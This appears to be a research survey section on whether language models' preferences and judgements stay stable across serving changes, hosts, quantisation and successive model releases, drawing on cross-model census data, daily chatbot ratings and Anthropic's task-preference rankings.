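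## Whether preferences last across model versions and serving conditions

A model that names cheddar across fifty wordings of a question today may name gouda next month, because the service has changed how it runs the model or the developer has replaced it with a successor. A checkpoint's preferences can't drift by themselves, because its weights are fixed. But most people use models through a service, where the same model name can refer to different checkpoints or to one checkpoint run in different ways.

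### The same models three months later

In July 2026, Parikh put the first 31 census questions to 44 models. The 41 models still available in September and October answered the same questions again. For each question, Parikh pooled all the models' answers in each round and compared the two pools. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between them was 0.031 bits, barely more than the 0.028 between random halves of the same runs. The most common answer changed on only two questions, from sapphire to diamond for a gemstone and from ant to butterfly for an insect. The gemstone change means little, because diamond led sapphire by only 30% to 27% in the full census.

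This tests the models' pooled answers, so a single model could change a great deal with little effect on the result. Each of the 41 models supplies about 2.4% of the answers. If 60% of the answers are cheddar and 40% are gouda, one model switching completely from cheddar to gouda moves the pool by about 0.0004 bits. Switches in opposite directions also cancel out. The result makes a general shift unlikely, but it doesn't show that each model kept its favourites.

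### The same chatbot every day for a month

Testing individual models requires asking each one repeatedly. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked Mistral's chatbot, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and two effort settings of Claude Opus 5 to rate the long-term effects of 40 US presidential actions on a scale from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. These ratings are judgements about consequences, so they are only indirect evidence about preferences for things like cheeses and names.

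| Ratings compared | Average difference, in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.55 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart, without Mistral | 0.46 to 0.62 |
| Different models, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 |

After almost a month, a chatbot's ratings were still closer to its own earlier ones than to another model's. Ratings from consecutive days already differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than ratings from the same day, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions each day, so this part of the change wasn't drift. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, again excluding Mistral.

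Mistral was the exception because the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its app mid-month. The most visible sign of the change in the app was a renamed menu option, but the average size of Mistral's ratings fell from 3.20 to 2.50 points and stayed there. Its comments on the actions became almost three times as long, and its ratings moved much closer to the other chatbots'.

Two Claude models temporarily answered differently. On six days, Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 as the end of its training data instead of the usual January. It wrote longer comments on those days. It also rated a set of hypothetical reforms lower, but its ratings of presidential actions hardly moved. Opus 5 became more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. At the higher effort setting, the share of zero ratings reached 14%, compared with 2.5% or less on other days. Vasilyev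 found no documented cause, and Opus 5 returned to normal on the day of the release.

None of these cases shows that a fixed checkpoint's judgements changed, because the companies may have served different weights or settings under the same name.

### Dated versions can change too

Providers can point some model names at newer versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 under such a name twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Researchers can avoid this by requesting a dated version, which should always refer to the same checkpoint.

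A model's behaviour may change even when its checkpoint is pinned. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a pinned checkpoint's answers in June and August. One component of its bias towards "yes" or "no" had halved, while another was unchanged. The model reasoned before 59% of its answers in June, but before all of them under the August settings that restored its reasoning. A service could therefore alter a model's apparent preferences without changing its weights.

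*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more dramatic result from an experiment on self-adapting agents that used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o as the evaluator. The measured effect averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation, but a technical fault, such as a program that no longer read the replies correctly, could also produce an exact zero every time.

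### The same model from different hosts

Any company can download an open model and serve it, so two people who request the same model on the same day may get different answers. OpenRouter sent Bruckner's requests for 31 models to two or more hosts each, which gave 34 pairs of hosts to compare:

| Fingerprints compared | Median divergence |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers | 0.140 |
| One model on two hosts | 0.227 |
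| Two different models | 0.463 |

Changing the host usually affects answers much less than changing the model does. In the comparison of half-samples, two sets of answers from one model were closer than two sets from different models 97% of the time, but this fell to 88% when the two sets from one model came from different hosts. At temperature 0, a model gave the same answer every time in 90.4% of cells on a single host, but in only 84.5% when Bruckner combined the hosts. A model's favourite answer can therefore be consistent on each host but differ between hosts.

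Ten of the 34 pairs were farther apart than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner writes that these ten differ more than two distinct models typically do, but that would require a much higher threshold. The most extreme pair, two hosts of Llama 3.2 3B, had a divergence of 0.716, well above the median for different models. GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and from OpenAI had a divergence of 0.392, below that median.

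A host can cause such differences without deceiving anyone. One common cause is quantisation, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save memory and money. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and a host may round it to 8 or 4. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the rounding slightly changes the scores the model computes.

Suppose cheddar's score is 0.1 higher than gouda's, which gives it 52.5% of the answers at temperature 1. If rounding during quantisation lowers cheddar's lead by 0.2, gouda becomes the favourite with 52.5%. With an original lead of 5, the same error would only reduce cheddar's share from 99.3% to 99.2%. Quantisation should therefore change close preferences much more often than firm ones.

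Coarser rounding of a model's weights is easier to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared quantised models with the originals on mathematics problems. For Llama, the test's detection score was 0.532 with 4-bit weights and 0.253 with 8-bit weights. A detectable difference can also be trivial. In the same paper, one statistical method flagged a host's copy of Mistral every time because a space was missing at the start of each reply.

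*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that hosts may also add a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text) or fine-tune the model further. Other hosts ignore settings. Bruckner switched reasoning off, but 14 combinations of model and host still returned some replies with reasoning, which Bruckner excluded.

Parikh ran Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning locally with 8-bit weights and compared it with the same model on OpenRouter. The two copies' most frequent answers differed on 38 of the 96 questions, almost as many as the 40 on which DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 differed. Quantisation may not be the main reason, because the service could have used other settings, and the local copy's answers varied enough for chance to change some of its most frequent answers. Still, a difference this large could be mistaken for a difference between models,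 so comparisons of related open models are more reliable when both run on the same host, as in Parikh's follow-up test of the DeepSeek pair.

### Newer models are often more conventional

A successor has different weights, so it may lose its predecessor's preferences even if the service stays the same. Parikh looked for a trend across 58 models from six families by correlating release order with surprisal. A negative correlation means that newer models' answers are more conventional. Release order alone can mislead, since a family may release a large model one month and a small one the next. Parikh therefore repeated the analysis with small models and flagships kept separate:

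| Family | All releases | Within the same tier |
|---|---|---|
| All six | −0.27 | −0.12 |
| All except Claude | −0.42 | −0.40 |
| GPT | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| Gemini | −0.95 | −0.89 (Flash models) |
| Grok | −0.60 | −0.60 |

When the tiers are separated, the correlation across all six families is small and could be due to chance ($p = 0.42$). The trend is clearer without Claude, but Parikh decided to exclude Claude only after seeing the data. Qwen's flagships also became more conventional, with a correlation of −0.70, while DeepSeek's scores rose and fell with no steady trend.

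Claude first followed the trend and then partly reversed it. Its surprisal fell from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, the lowest score in the census. In the fifth generation, surprisal rose to 1.67 for Opus 5, 1.76 for Fable 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5, but stayed between 1.19 and 1.35 for Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Among Claude's flagships, the correlation is +0.40.

These trends don't show whether a successor inherits a particular favourite, because favourites can change while the average surprisal stays the same. Fable 5.1's average surprisal is 0.46 bits lower than Fable 5's, so it can't have kept all of its predecessor's unusual answers, but the drop doesn't show whether gouda was one of the answers it lost.

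Parikh's search for pairs of models with the same rare answers hints that newer versions may inherit preferences from older ones. After Parikh adjusted for how often each model gives an answer other than the most common one, the pairs that stood out most included GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, and Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. But no pair passed Parikh's stricter test.

Some habits last across model versions and others change. The goblin habit lasted from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a much wider range of names than Sonnet 4.5. Larger changes in behaviour between generations are also common. *The Moving Target* (2026) made 40 comparisons between adjacent generations of open chat models on tests of trustworthiness. Scores moved by an average of 8.0 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 expected from chance, and almost half of the changes were for the worse.

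### Which tasks successive Claude models choose

Developers can compare preferences across their own models more directly. For its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave four models pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 and asked them to complete the task they preferred in each pair. It then calculated each task's Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess that rises when a model chooses the task over a highly rated alternative.

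All four models ranked harassment, sabotage and similar tasks lowest, but their favourite tasks varied more. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to choose debugging and mathematical proofs, while Mythos Preview preferred philosophical or futuristic creative projects. Inventing languages and imaginary worlds was a new theme among the top tasks of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

The September card for Mythos 5.1 repeats the comparison with 3,640 tasks and newer models. Anthropic's summaries of each model's 20 highest-rated tasks include these themes:

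| Model | Inventing languages | AI alignment or introspection | Urgent or deadline-driven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sonnet 5 | No | No | Yes |
| Opus 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | No | Yes | Yes |

Mythos 5.1 therefore kept some of Mythos 5's favourite subjects but not its liking for invented languages. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the top 20 are only about 0.5% of the tasks. A language task that fell from 15th place to 40th would drop off the list, even though the model would still choose it over nearly every other task.

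The broader preference behind the invented languages seems to have lasted. In the April tests, Mythos Preview liked inventing music, mathematics or ecosystems as much as inventing languages, but it liked writing a simple list of made-up words much less. Anthropic concluded that the model was drawn to complexity and novelty rather than to languages as such. Mythos 5.1 still strongly prefers tasks that involve inventing something to tasks that reproduce existing knowledge, as do Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

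These rankings depend on how the question is worded, which limits how finely they can be compared. When Anthropic reworded the choice for Mythos Preview, for example by asking which task seemed most enjoyable, most of the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.73 to 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.48 when the question was which task was most helpful.

The September card also reports how models ranked possible changes to their own circumstances, such as being able to end a conversation. Mythos 5.1's ranking agreed closely with Mythos 5's (0.93) and Opus 5's (0.92), and less with those of three other Claude models (0.48 to 0.82). The pattern continued at least broadly in the next release, where Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the model's welfare assessment.

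Anthropic suggests that documents that change little between models, such as Claude's constitution, may explain why recent models are so similar on its welfare tests. Shared weights or training data could have the same effect, and comparing the models can't separate these causes. Anthropic also doesn't know why the models differ in other ways, such as how often they choose a change to their own circumstances over being more helpful to users.
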